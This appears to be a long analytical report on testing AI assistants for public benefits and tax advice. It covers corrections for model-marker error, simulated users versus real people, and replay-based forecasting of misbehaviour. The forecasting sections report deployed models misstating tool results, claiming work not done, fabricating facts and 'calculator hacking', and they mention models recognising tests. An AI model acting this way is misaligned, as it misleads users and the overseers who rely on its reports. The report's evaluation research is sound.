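*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by first expressing the observed pass rate in terms of the unknown true rate. If experts would pass 788 of 1,000 points, the marker passes 81.7% of those (644) and 17.5% of the other 212 (37). The total is 681, which matches the observed rate of 68.1%. The formula reverses this calculation to get the true rate from the observed one.

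With these error rates, a model that satisfied the experts on every point would score only about 82%, and one that satisfied them on none would still score 17.5%. Claude Opus 5's 76.93% is therefore close to the highest score this marker would give, and correcting for the errors raises it to about 93%. Vals AI says that the leading score "still falls well short" of what unsupervised use would require. The corrected figure makes that conclusion less certain, though it measures performance on individual points on a list rather than whole answers.

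The marker's errors also shrink the differences between conditions. Correcting for them raises observed scores above about 49% and lowers those below it. The average for single replies without search falls from 28.2% to about 17%, while the average with both tools rises from 58.4% to about 64%. The gain from conversation grows from 24.5 points to about 38. Hints from the simulated claimant would inflate the published gain, while the marker's errors reduce it, so an agency cannot tell whether 24.5 points is too high or too low.

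### Why the corrected score is rough

A few marking decisions have a large effect on the result. If the marker had passed 72 of the 82 points that satisfied the experts, instead of 67, Claude Opus 4.8's corrected score would be 72%. If it had passed 62, the score would be 87%. Allowing for chance in all three rates, the corrected score could be anywhere from the high 60s to the low 90s. The true range is wider, because the 122 points come from only 20 answers, and one unusual answer can affect six points at once.

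The uncertainty is more obvious for the leading model, Claude Opus 5. If the marker's true-pass rate were 75%, which the sample does not rule out, the model's corrected score would be 103%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) traces this instability to the formula's denominator, which is the difference between the true-pass and false-pass rates. The difference is 1 for a perfect marker and 0 for one that passes points at random. Dividing by a small difference magnifies errors in the other numbers. Here the difference is 0.64, so an error of one percentage point in the observed score becomes about 1.6 percentage points in the corrected score.

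A larger sample would reduce this uncertainty, but the marker's error rates might still not apply to the 68.1%. The experts graded answers that GPT-5.5 gave without web search, whereas the 68.1% is Claude Opus 4.8's score with search. Applying those rates to Claude Opus 4.8 assumes that the marker makes the same mistakes on both sets of answers, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls judge invariance. This assumption may well be wrong, because answers that draw on web pages may contain more detail for the marker to misread, and Claude Opus 4.7 may mark other Claude models more leniently. Four of the five highest scores in October 2026 belonged to Claude models. They may be the best, but checking only GPT-5.5's answers could not show whether the marker favours them. If the marker wrongly passed 30% of Claude Opus 4.8's bad points instead of 17.5%, the corrected score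 would be 74%.

The rates may not fit every model. Claude Haiku 4.5's published score with single replies and no search was 15.2%, below the 17.5% expected from a model that gets every reply wrong, so the formula gives a negative number. Either the small sample made the estimated false-pass rate too high, or the marker was stricter with those replies.

An agency planning to launch one particular assistant can avoid the assumption by having experts grade a random sample of that assistant's answers. It can then use the formula or a simpler method called prediction-powered inference, which takes the average gap between the experts' and the marker's grades in the sample and adds it to the marker's score on the full test. The two methods give nearly the same result for GPT-5.5, whose answers the experts graded. Its score of 58.9% in conversations without search becomes 64% or 65% with the formula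 and 65% or 66% with the added gap.

With error rates like those above, experts would need to grade only 1,000 points, from about 160 answers, to bring the margin of error down to roughly five percentage points either way. The margin would be somewhat wider if mistakes cluster within answers. But the correction only estimates what the experts would have decided, so it cannot reveal an outdated rule in their list.

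### Cases checked against a model of the law

Testers can work out the right result for each case from a formal model of the law, a set of rules that a computer can run, instead of relying on a list of points. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) does this for US taxes and benefits. It compares the amounts that language models calculate with those from PolicyEngine's own software, across 100 households and 18 kinds of result. On 30 September 2026, GPT-6 Sol ranked first of 46 models, with 95.0% of its results matching exactly.

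The same model scored 56.63% on Public Benefits Bench and ranked 40th of 50. Claude Opus 5 ranked first on that test but 20th on PolicyBench, with 84.0%. Part of the shortfall arose because PolicyBench switched off the model's extended reasoning, and a second run with reasoning on gave 90.0%. An agency would still choose a different model depending on which test it used. Calculating a benefit from known facts is evidently a different task from advising someone who asks about a lost card or a missed interview, and a formal model can mark only the results that its rules produce.

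Danish researchers plan to combine a formal model with conversation and caseworkers' knowledge. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot in which a language model interprets what the citizen writes and a separate program applies the rules. The researchers have a working prototype for Denmark's old Covid-19 guidance on close contacts and are encoding the rules on extra study grants for students with disabilities.

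They write the rules as a graph, in which boxes stand for actions and arrows show what each action permits, requires or rules out. In the part of the study-grant rules they show, a case manager who asks an applicant for more medical information must then set a deadline. The applicant can send the information or ask for an extension. If the applicant does neither, the agency decides using the information it has, and often rejects the application. The warning about this is on page 14 of a 21-page guideline, where a student could easily miss it.

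Such a graph can supply test cases as well as answers. A tester could invent a student who has received a request for medical information and wants to deal with it after the exams. The graph shows what happens if the deadline passes, and the tester can check whether the chatbot warns the student. The simulated student would need only the personal facts, since the correct outcome stays in the graph. This would avoid the flaw in the Missouri sample.

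Chalkidis and colleagues intend to build a large collection of synthetic cases. Caseworkers would review and refine each one so that it resembles real practice. The researchers would prefer real conversations but cannot use them for privacy and legal reasons. Experts would judge whether the chatbot reached the legally correct outcome, understood what the citizen had said, communicated clearly and took no unnecessary steps. A model marker would then do much of the grading, once it had been calibrated against the experts' judgments. The collection does not exist yet, and the researchers report no accuracy figures for the prototype.

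The test could also miss errors in how the guideline was encoded, because the chatbot takes its conclusions from the same kind of graph that would supply the correct outcomes. If the person who encoded the guideline got a deadline wrong, the chatbot and the answer key would contain the same mistake, and the test would score the wrong answer as correct. To catch the mistake, caseworkers would have to work out the outcome themselves from the original guideline.

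Testing against the graph is better suited to finding errors of interpretation. In the Covid-19 prototype, the software asked a user "Do you live with the infected?" The user replied that it was a neighbour, and the software correctly recorded "No". Had it recorded "Yes", the rules would have accepted the value and produced a conclusion that followed from them but did not apply to the user. The prototype displays its interpretation so that the user can correct it. A simulated user that always checks the interpretation would make this safeguard look more effective than it would be with people who skip it.

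## Whether simulated users behave like people

The simulated claimant in Public Benefits Bench could see the points that a good answer should contain, and its designers could fix that by rewriting its instructions. Its manner of conversing might be harder to fix. An agency that forecasts from simulated conversations relies on three premises and a conclusion:

1. Simulated users ask for what people ask for.
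2. They disclose what people disclose.
3. They react to the assistant's replies as people do.
4. An assistant that succeeds with simulated users will therefore succeed about as often with people.

Most of the evidence comes from outside government. In two studies, people and language models played the customer in the same tasks from τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a test in which an AI agent handles requests from customers of an online shop or an airline. In one task, the customer must exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one, hear all the options and choose the most expensive. The agent fails unless the shop's database ends up exactly as the task requires.

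### What simulated users ask and disclose

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 real chatbot conversations in 16 domains, such as health, finance and job applications. They summarised what each user wanted and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. Real users and GPT-5.2, which played a persona written for each task, both sent about seven messages per conversation, but real users wrote 150 words and GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102. Simulated users broke the tasks into different steps than real users did, said more about their relationships, past and plans, and were easier to satisfy.

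*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people in the United States on all 165 tasks in τ-bench. About 29% of the people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer typed only a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, and answered "I am not sure" when it asked which order to look for. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, volunteered that it had forgotten the order number, and finished in three turns, compared with the person's eight.

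Simulated users also ask more questions than people do. The other τ-bench study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), found a question in 18.8% of simulated users' messages and 9.8% of people's. Each extra question gives an assistant another chance to supply something it left out, so a test with simulated users would tend to hide the harm from incomplete answers, which people may simply accept.

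### How they react

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, looked at real conversations in which a chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Language models read each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, pushed back in the user's role after 27.1% of each.

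Luna responded mainly to whether the chatbot was right. It pushed back after 21% of the chatbot's challenges that another model judged correct and 49% of those judged incorrect. People pushed back after 19% and 24%, respectively. In one conversation, the user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

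Suppose an agency's assistant wrongly tells a claimant that her savings disqualify her from a benefit. A simulated claimant like Luna would often dispute this, and the assistant might then correct itself. Most real claimants would probably not know the assistant was wrong, so the test would record a correction that seldom happens in real use.

Some recent models do not have this fault. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 distinguished between challenges and endorsements about as much as people did, though they pushed back far more often overall, with Sonnet doing so after 50% of challenges. Language models did all the labelling in this study. When Huang tried two other models as judges, the labels from one of them showed almost no difference between Luna and people.

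Some real users give up, which matters for benefits that many eligible people never claim. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between a sales chatbot and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom eventually paid. At several points in each conversation, one model wrote the customer's next message based on the real conversation so far, and another model classified the real and simulated messages. For customers who eventually paid, the simulated messages closely matched the real ones. Among those who did not, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The simulated customers asked about the price at points where the real ones said "not now" and stopped.

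Chen then told the simulator that it could be impatient or lose interest. Its replies became much less keen on average, but they were also too reluctant when it played people who had in fact bought, so the instruction had not taught it which people lose interest.

Chen also objects to studies that pay people to play customers. A participant told to return an air purifier cannot decide that the refund isn't worth the trouble, whereas a pensioner daunted by a claim form can give up. The τ-bench studies therefore cannot show how often people give up, and they may make simulated users look more realistic than they are.

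### Calibration error

Differences in manner would matter less if assistants succeeded equally often with simulated users and with people. Seshadri and colleagues measured this on 18 of the retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They first ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, then chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those the agent always failed to those it always completed. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four tasks.

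Their calibration error is the average gap between the two success rates, weighted by how many of the human conversations fall at each level:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |success with peopleᵢ − success with simulated usersᵢ|

Here wᵢ is the share of human conversations at level i, and the vertical bars mean that the direction of the gap is ignored. Take an invented test with two levels:

| Level | Share of human conversations | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Gap in points |
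|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| Hard | 40% | 10% | 40% | 30 |

The error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24 points. Yet the average success rate is 58% with both real and simulated users, because the simulated users make easy tasks look too easy and hard tasks look too hard, and the two errors cancel out. A forecast could therefore get the average exactly right and still be off by 20 points at one difficulty level and 30 at the other.

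Something similar happened in the real study. The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. Because of how the researchers chose the tasks, success with simulated users averaged 50%, so a forecast of the overall rate would have missed by only about five points. But the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and with 39.0% on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

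Part of the 15.1 points probably comes from the selection of tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in five still has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), which would put the task in the "never succeeds" group. In a second round of simulated conversations, the agent would then score above zero on that group and, for the same reason, below 100% on the easiest one. GPT-4o would therefore show some calibration error even when predicting its own results.

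The results also differed between groups of participants:

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
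| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulation gave a single success rate of 50% for all users, which was almost exactly right on average for speakers of Standard American English but nearly 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between the dialects remained statistically significant after controlling for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, but the differences between countries were not significant. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from other differences between those groups. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers included only 22 people.

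The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If two suppliers tested their assistants with different simulators, an agency could mistake a nine-point gap caused by the simulators for a difference in quality.

### "Easy mode"

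Zhou, Sun and colleagues used a newer agent, GPT-5.2, and had three separate batches of people attempt every task. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most lenient. A forecast based on that simulator would have predicted a failure rate of 22%, when the rate with people was 36%. The researchers call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers who give all their information at once, stay polite and help the agent past its mistakes.

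People's own mistakes probably explain some of the gap. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. A paid participant may overlook half of an instruction that a real customer would care about. But most such failures still matter for a public service, because a claimant who misunderstands a question and so gets the wrong answer loses money whoever was at fault.

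People also differ from one another, so even a perfect simulator would show some calibration error. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared batches of people with each other, the error was 8.1 points. The error was 9.6 for GPT-4o and 8.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so on this measure Claude predicted the results of a group of people about as well as another group would. But Claude scored only 60 out of 100 on the researchers' overall index of resemblance to people, while GPT-4o scored 71 and people compared with each other scored 93. A simulator can therefore match people's success rates without behaving much like them. An agency would also have to run the tasks with people to identify the best of the 31 simulators, and doing so would already give it the human success rate.

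Participants judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those that passed. Even an accurate forecast of the check's result would therefore be weak evidence of whether users felt they had got what they came for.

### Medical decisions with and without people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment at Oxford with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read a description of an illness, such as a sudden severe headache, and had to choose among five responses ranging from self-care to an ambulance and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at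 home, mostly search engines and health websites.

The researchers also gave the descriptions directly to the models, and later replaced the participants with simulated patients who consulted the same three models:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

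The control group was better than the people using models at naming a relevant condition and about as good at choosing the response.

Information was lost in both directions between the participants and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, though they could nearly always name one when given the full description. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary facts, and in nine of those the participant never added any symptoms. The participants had the whole description in front of them but did not know which parts mattered. Even when the model had named the right condition, many participants did not put it in their answer.

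The simulated patients reproduced part of this loss. They named a relevant condition much less often than the models alone, but much more often than people did. They did no worse than the models alone at choosing a response, so that part of the simulation measured the models' knowledge but not the difficulty of conveying it to people.

Simulated patients might still be useful if they did worse on the same scenarios as people did. Bean and colleagues tested this by regressing human scores on simulated scores across the ten scenarios. For the choice of response, people scored only two to three points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. The slopes are weak partly because the simulated patients were so uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right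 response or none did. The margins of error are also wide, with only ten scenarios per model. Even so, an agency could not have used these simulated patients to find out where people would struggle.

### What carries over to benefits and tax

Claimants have the same difficulty knowing what to disclose. Someone asking about a means-tested benefit may leave out a partner's savings because they don't know that the savings count, just as the Oxford participants left out symptoms. An assistant can ask, but in Canada's trials of AI Answers some users never replied to clarifying questions. People may also have trouble choosing among suggestions. The Oxford models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The conditions that participants finally listed were correct only slightly more often, at 39%. A claimant told about three benefits that might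 apply has to make a similar choice.

These numbers do not apply to public services. A diagnosis is a judgement under uncertainty, but many tax questions have one answer on an official page, and an assistant that has found the page can use it to work out which facts to ask for. The shop's agent changes orders, whereas assistants such as GOV.UK Chat give information, so the database check has no equivalent for them. Claimants also know their own circumstances and have money at stake, which could make them more careful than paid participants, or more anxious and less clear.

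Simulated users can make an assistant look either better or worse than it would with real people. GPT-4o, acting as the agent, did worse on the hardest retail tasks with simulated users than with people. Subtracting the same amount from every simulated score would therefore correct some forecasts and worsen others.

Another reason not to reuse the figures is that they come from older models. The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and GPT-4o was also the agent in *Lost in Simulation*. Today's assistants know more and may be better at asking for missing facts. But a stronger model does not necessarily simulate users more realistically. Across the 31 simulators that Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested, more capable models resembled people more closely only in OpenAI's GPT series. Huang's results with GPT-6 Luna show that a model released in 2026 can still react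 differently from the person it simulates.

### Attempts to make simulators more faithful

The easiest remedy is to change the simulated user's instructions, but the effects are unpredictable. When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to be less polite, its calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and home city increased it for Kenyan participants by 8.6. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used their own findings to write a prompt instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. The model became less polite and gave less information up front, as intended, but its calibration error on 50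 tasks rose from 18 points to 29.

Huang showed Luna real users' replies to similar challenges and endorsements. This brought Luna's overall rate of pushback closer to people's, but it still pushed back equally often against both. When told to use only knowledge that the user had shown and to respond to whether the assistant agreed, Luna distinguished between challenges and endorsements about as much as people did, though it still disputed incorrect challenges as often as before.

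Other researchers train simulators on real conversations. UserLM is a small model trained to write users' messages instead of an assistant's. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, it came closer than most prompted models to people's rate of grammatical errors, and it wrote 90 words per conversation, compared with 150 for people. On τ-bench, however, it sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent. Agents succeeded less often with UserLM and three other specially trained simulators than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attributed this to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions.

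In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) combine the two approaches. They train a small model on real conversations to write commands about behaviour and style, which a larger model follows while it plays the user. They report that, on 483 of the human conversations from the τ-bench study of 451 people, this method matched human success rates and failures more closely than other ways of giving simulators a persona. In one version of their test, though, the small model first reads the complete conversation that the simulator will re-enact. The training discourages it from passing on clues about the outcome but cannot rule this out. An agency about to launch its first assistant has no such conversations, so it would have to use the other version, which invents new users from patterns in the training data.

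Kantharuban and Mueller also argue that testers should check realism and outcomes separately, because the methods that look most human are not always those that reproduce people's successes and failures. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a study of coding assistants, four judges compared pairs of conversations and tried to identify the real user. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time, so they did little better than guessing. But a simulated user can sound human and still be a poor judge of the work. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user that asked two AI agents for a logo and a banner. One agent delivered image files, and the other only text to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

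### Ranking assistants and checking against people

An agency may only need to know which of several assistants is best, and simulated users could rank them correctly even if they overestimated every success rate. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested this with six simulators, including some built on recent models, and nine agents that make things such as web apps and games. They compared each simulator's ranking of the agents with one based on real users' reactions. The highest agreement was 0.67 on Kendall's scale, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. At 0.67, about 30 of the 36 possible pairs of agents are in the right order. A simulator built on Claude Sonnet 5, which had the highest overall score in the study, reached 0.44, or about 26 pairs in the right order. Rankings this accurate are good enough to discard the weakest candidates but not to choose between the top two.

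Averaging results from several simulators helps only if their errors differ. *Wrong Together* (2026) examines whether simulators share errors, and notes that any correction of simulated results needs checking against evidence from people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend that testers use simulators for the broad comparison, then have people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes easy and hard ones.

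The human results can also correct the simulated score through prediction-powered inference, the average-gap method that works for model markers. Suppose an agency runs 1,000 tasks with simulated users and repeats 100 of them with people, and the assistant succeeds 78% of the time with the simulated users and 64% with the people. The correction helps only if simulated users and people tend to succeed on the same tasks. The 100 human conversations alone give a margin of error of about nine points. If the two sets of results are unrelated, the correction widens the margin to about 12 points, because it adds the simulator's noise. The margin narrows once the correlation exceeds roughly 0.43, but at 0.6 it is still about eight points. With simulated patients like those in the Oxford study, the agency would do better to ignore the simulation and recruit more people.

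Simulated users are easier to defend as a way of finding failures, because an expert can see that an answer in a transcript is wrong without knowing how often it will occur. In the Oxford study, two participants described the symptoms of the same brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Testers could look for such inconsistencies by having a simulator phrase one question about Pension Credit in a hundred ways, and any contradictions would be worth fixing.

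However, tests with simulated users will expose some kinds of failure more readily than others. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent gave wrong or missing information in 31% of conversations with simulated users, more than with any group of people (12% to 24%). But it left out a required action in only 18% of conversations with simulated users, compared with 25% for young speakers of African American Vernacular English. If a simulated claimant always mentions their partner's savings, for example, the test won't show what the assistant says to someone who doesn't mention them.

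## Replaying real conversations to a new system

Simulated users differ from real ones in what they ask, disclose and dispute. Testers can avoid this problem with a replay, in which they feed citizens' past conversations to a new system and record its replies.

Suppose a claimant once typed "got a letter saying i owe 340 but i told them about the job in march??" to a benefits office's old chatbot. A simulated user would probably have named the benefit and explained the job. A replay sends the new assistant the claimant's exact message, and a specialist marks the reply. The test stops there because nobody knows how the claimant would have responded to the new reply. A simulated user can continue the conversation, but the claimant's side of it is then made up.

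Replay therefore helps most with the first of the five premises, that test questions resemble the questions citizens will ask. Testers still have to decide how to mark the replies, since real messages don't come with correct answers. They also can't learn from replay whether claimants would answer a clarifying question.

### OpenAI's five steps

Williams and colleagues based their forecasts for ChatGPT on a form of replay that OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. They proceed as follows:

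1. They pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep the conversation up to each chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live service.
3. Software searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list and fix the instructions that a model marker will use to detect each one. The share of replies in which the marker finds a behaviour is their forecast for that behaviour.
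5. After release, they run the same marker with the same instructions on real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

The search for unlisted misbehaviour has had one success, which was retrospective. It would have found "calculator hacking" before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT during the period they studied.

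Replayed conversations are also hard for the model to distinguish from real ones. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from real use or from a test, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For each of six conventional kinds of test, including maths problems and coding tasks, it labelled at least 98.9% as tests. Replays therefore give a model little chance to recognise a test and behave better because of it.

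Williams and colleagues' sample excluded business customers, people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and conversations with attached files. A benefits office that did the same would miss conversations in which someone uploads a photograph of a letter and asks what it means.

Each replay covers a single reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That may not hold for benefits advice, where the right answer can depend on a fact the claimant gives in the second or third message. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) also evaluates one turn at a time. It uses logs from a health chatbot's pilot to estimate how other choices of tool and style would have worked, and makes no claim about long conversations. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds simulated users from recorded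 sessions with coding assistants to get past this limit. A simulated user can respond to replies the real person never saw, but from that point on the test is a simulation rather than a replay.

### Measuring error as a ratio

Williams and colleagues measure calibration by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. In OpenAI's example, if a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 per 100,000 are both off by a factor of 1.5.

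A ratio makes it possible to compare behaviours whose rates differ widely. In the test on GPT-5.4, the observed rates ran from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. An error of 5 per 100,000 would hardly matter for the most common behaviour, but for the rarest it could make the forecast more than three times the observed rate.

A count of zero would make the ratio infinite or undefined, so the researchers add half an event to every count and one to the number of replies. Suppose an agency replays 50,000 questions and never sees the assistant give a wrong bank account number for tax payments. The agency's forecast is then 0.5 ÷ 50,001, or about 1 in 100,000.

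The ratio doesn't reflect how many people an error affects. If an agency forecasts 2 wrong answers and gets 6, the error is a factor of 3, the same as if it forecasts 2,000 and gets 6,000. The ratio is also the same whether a forecast is too high or too low by a given factor, although an agency that expects too few wrong answers may launch a system it should have held back.

### How the forecasts for GPT-5.4 turned out

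Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, such as hate, and most of the others involved deception or evasion. The researchers took real conversations with GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study, and replayed them to GPT-5.4. They later checked the forecasts against about 700,000 real conversations from March 2026.

They compared replay with two simpler methods. The first was OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, which uses real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. The second was to assume that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2.

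Replay was better than difficult prompts at predicting the direction of large changes. The comparison covers only forbidden content and pools the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 13 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 and difficult prompts for 7. For GPT-5.4 alone, replay was right on all four and difficult prompts on two. Three of the six misses for difficult prompts concerned extremism, a category in which no model had failed any prompt, so the test could not detect a change. Replay had no advantage on the 14 smaller changes, where it was right on 8 and difficult prompts on 9.

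The rates themselves were harder to predict. These are six of the 20 behaviours, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents results from its tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Claims to have done work it has not done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
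| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Fabricates facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

Replay's forecasts were within a factor of two of the observed rate for 15 of the 20 behaviours, compared with 13 for forecasts that assumed no change. Replay was closer than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The researchers' main statistical test measures how surprising the observed counts would be if the forecasts were true. On that test, replay did no better overall than assuming no change.

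Fabricated facts worsened that result more than calculator hacking did, despite the much smaller ratio, because the forecast missed about 195 fabrications per 100,000 replies and only about 34 cases of calculator hacking. If the forecast had matched the old rate for fabricated facts, replay would have done slightly better on average.

The evidence is also weaker because the figures above come from forecasts made after GPT-5.4's release. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, but those did not significantly outperform either of the simpler methods. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before they looked at the outcomes.

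An agency that changes the model behind an existing assistant should therefore compare the error rate in its replay with the old model's error rate, which can serve as a forecast with no extra work. This comparison is less useful for an agency replacing a scripted chatbot. A chatbot that picks from approved replies cannot fabricate a fact, so its record can't be used to predict how often its successor will.

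### What caused the largest errors

A replay can mispredict a new system's behavior because users ask the new system different things, or because the replay's technical conditions differ from those of the live service. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes after GPT-5.4's release by replaying the model's own conversations to it. Since the model and conversations were the same, a gap between the rates of a behavior in the replay and in the live service pointed to the technical conditions. They then compared this replay with the one based on GPT-5.2's conversations to find how much the change in what users wrote mattered.

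A tax office might replay last year's messages and forecast 20 wrong deadlines per 10,000 answers. After launch, it replays the new messages and gets 25, while the live assistant gives 50. The change in messages accounts for a factor of 1.25 and the difference in technical conditions for a factor of 2, which multiply to the full error of 2.5. If the live assistant had given 20 wrong deadlines, the two errors would have cancelled out and the forecast would have looked perfect.

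For GPT-5.4, the technical conditions of the replays caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was running the replays through different software from the live service, and they have since corrected this. Tools whose results change over time are a harder problem. For example, a model that searches the web during a replay in April does not get the results it would have got in March.

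A separate study of coding assistants used another model to imitate the responses of the tools the assistants called. Researchers gave this model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

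An assistant that answers from official pages also depends on the outside world, but an agency can control this dependence more easily. If a tax office replays February's questions in September, the assistant will find September's pages, with new thresholds and a different next deadline. The office needs a copy of February's pages to compare the replay with what an assistant actually said that month. To forecast a launch, it should use the pages that will be live at launch and mark the replies by the rules in force then. Engineers could copy and date GOV.UK Chat's prepared store of guidance, but for Canada's AI Answers they would have to redirect its live downloads to an archive.

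OpenAI has continued to use the method. For its safety report on GPT-5.6, it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations to GPT-5.5 itself and found a median error of 1.5 from technical conditions alone. It could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its replay software too much since making them. An agency could face the same problem if it improved its software or marking instructions between forecast and launch without keeping the old versions.

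Comparing two replays is more reliable than comparing a replay with real use, because errors that both replays share tend to cancel out. OpenAI took this approach when it compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra also reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as a GPT-5.6 model. An agency can compare two candidate assistants this way to learn which makes fewer mistakes, even if it cannot trust the error rate measured for either one.

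### Replaying public conversations

Auditors and most agencies have no access to ChatGPT's logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free use of ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of the conversations, had five newer OpenAI models write the final reply, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

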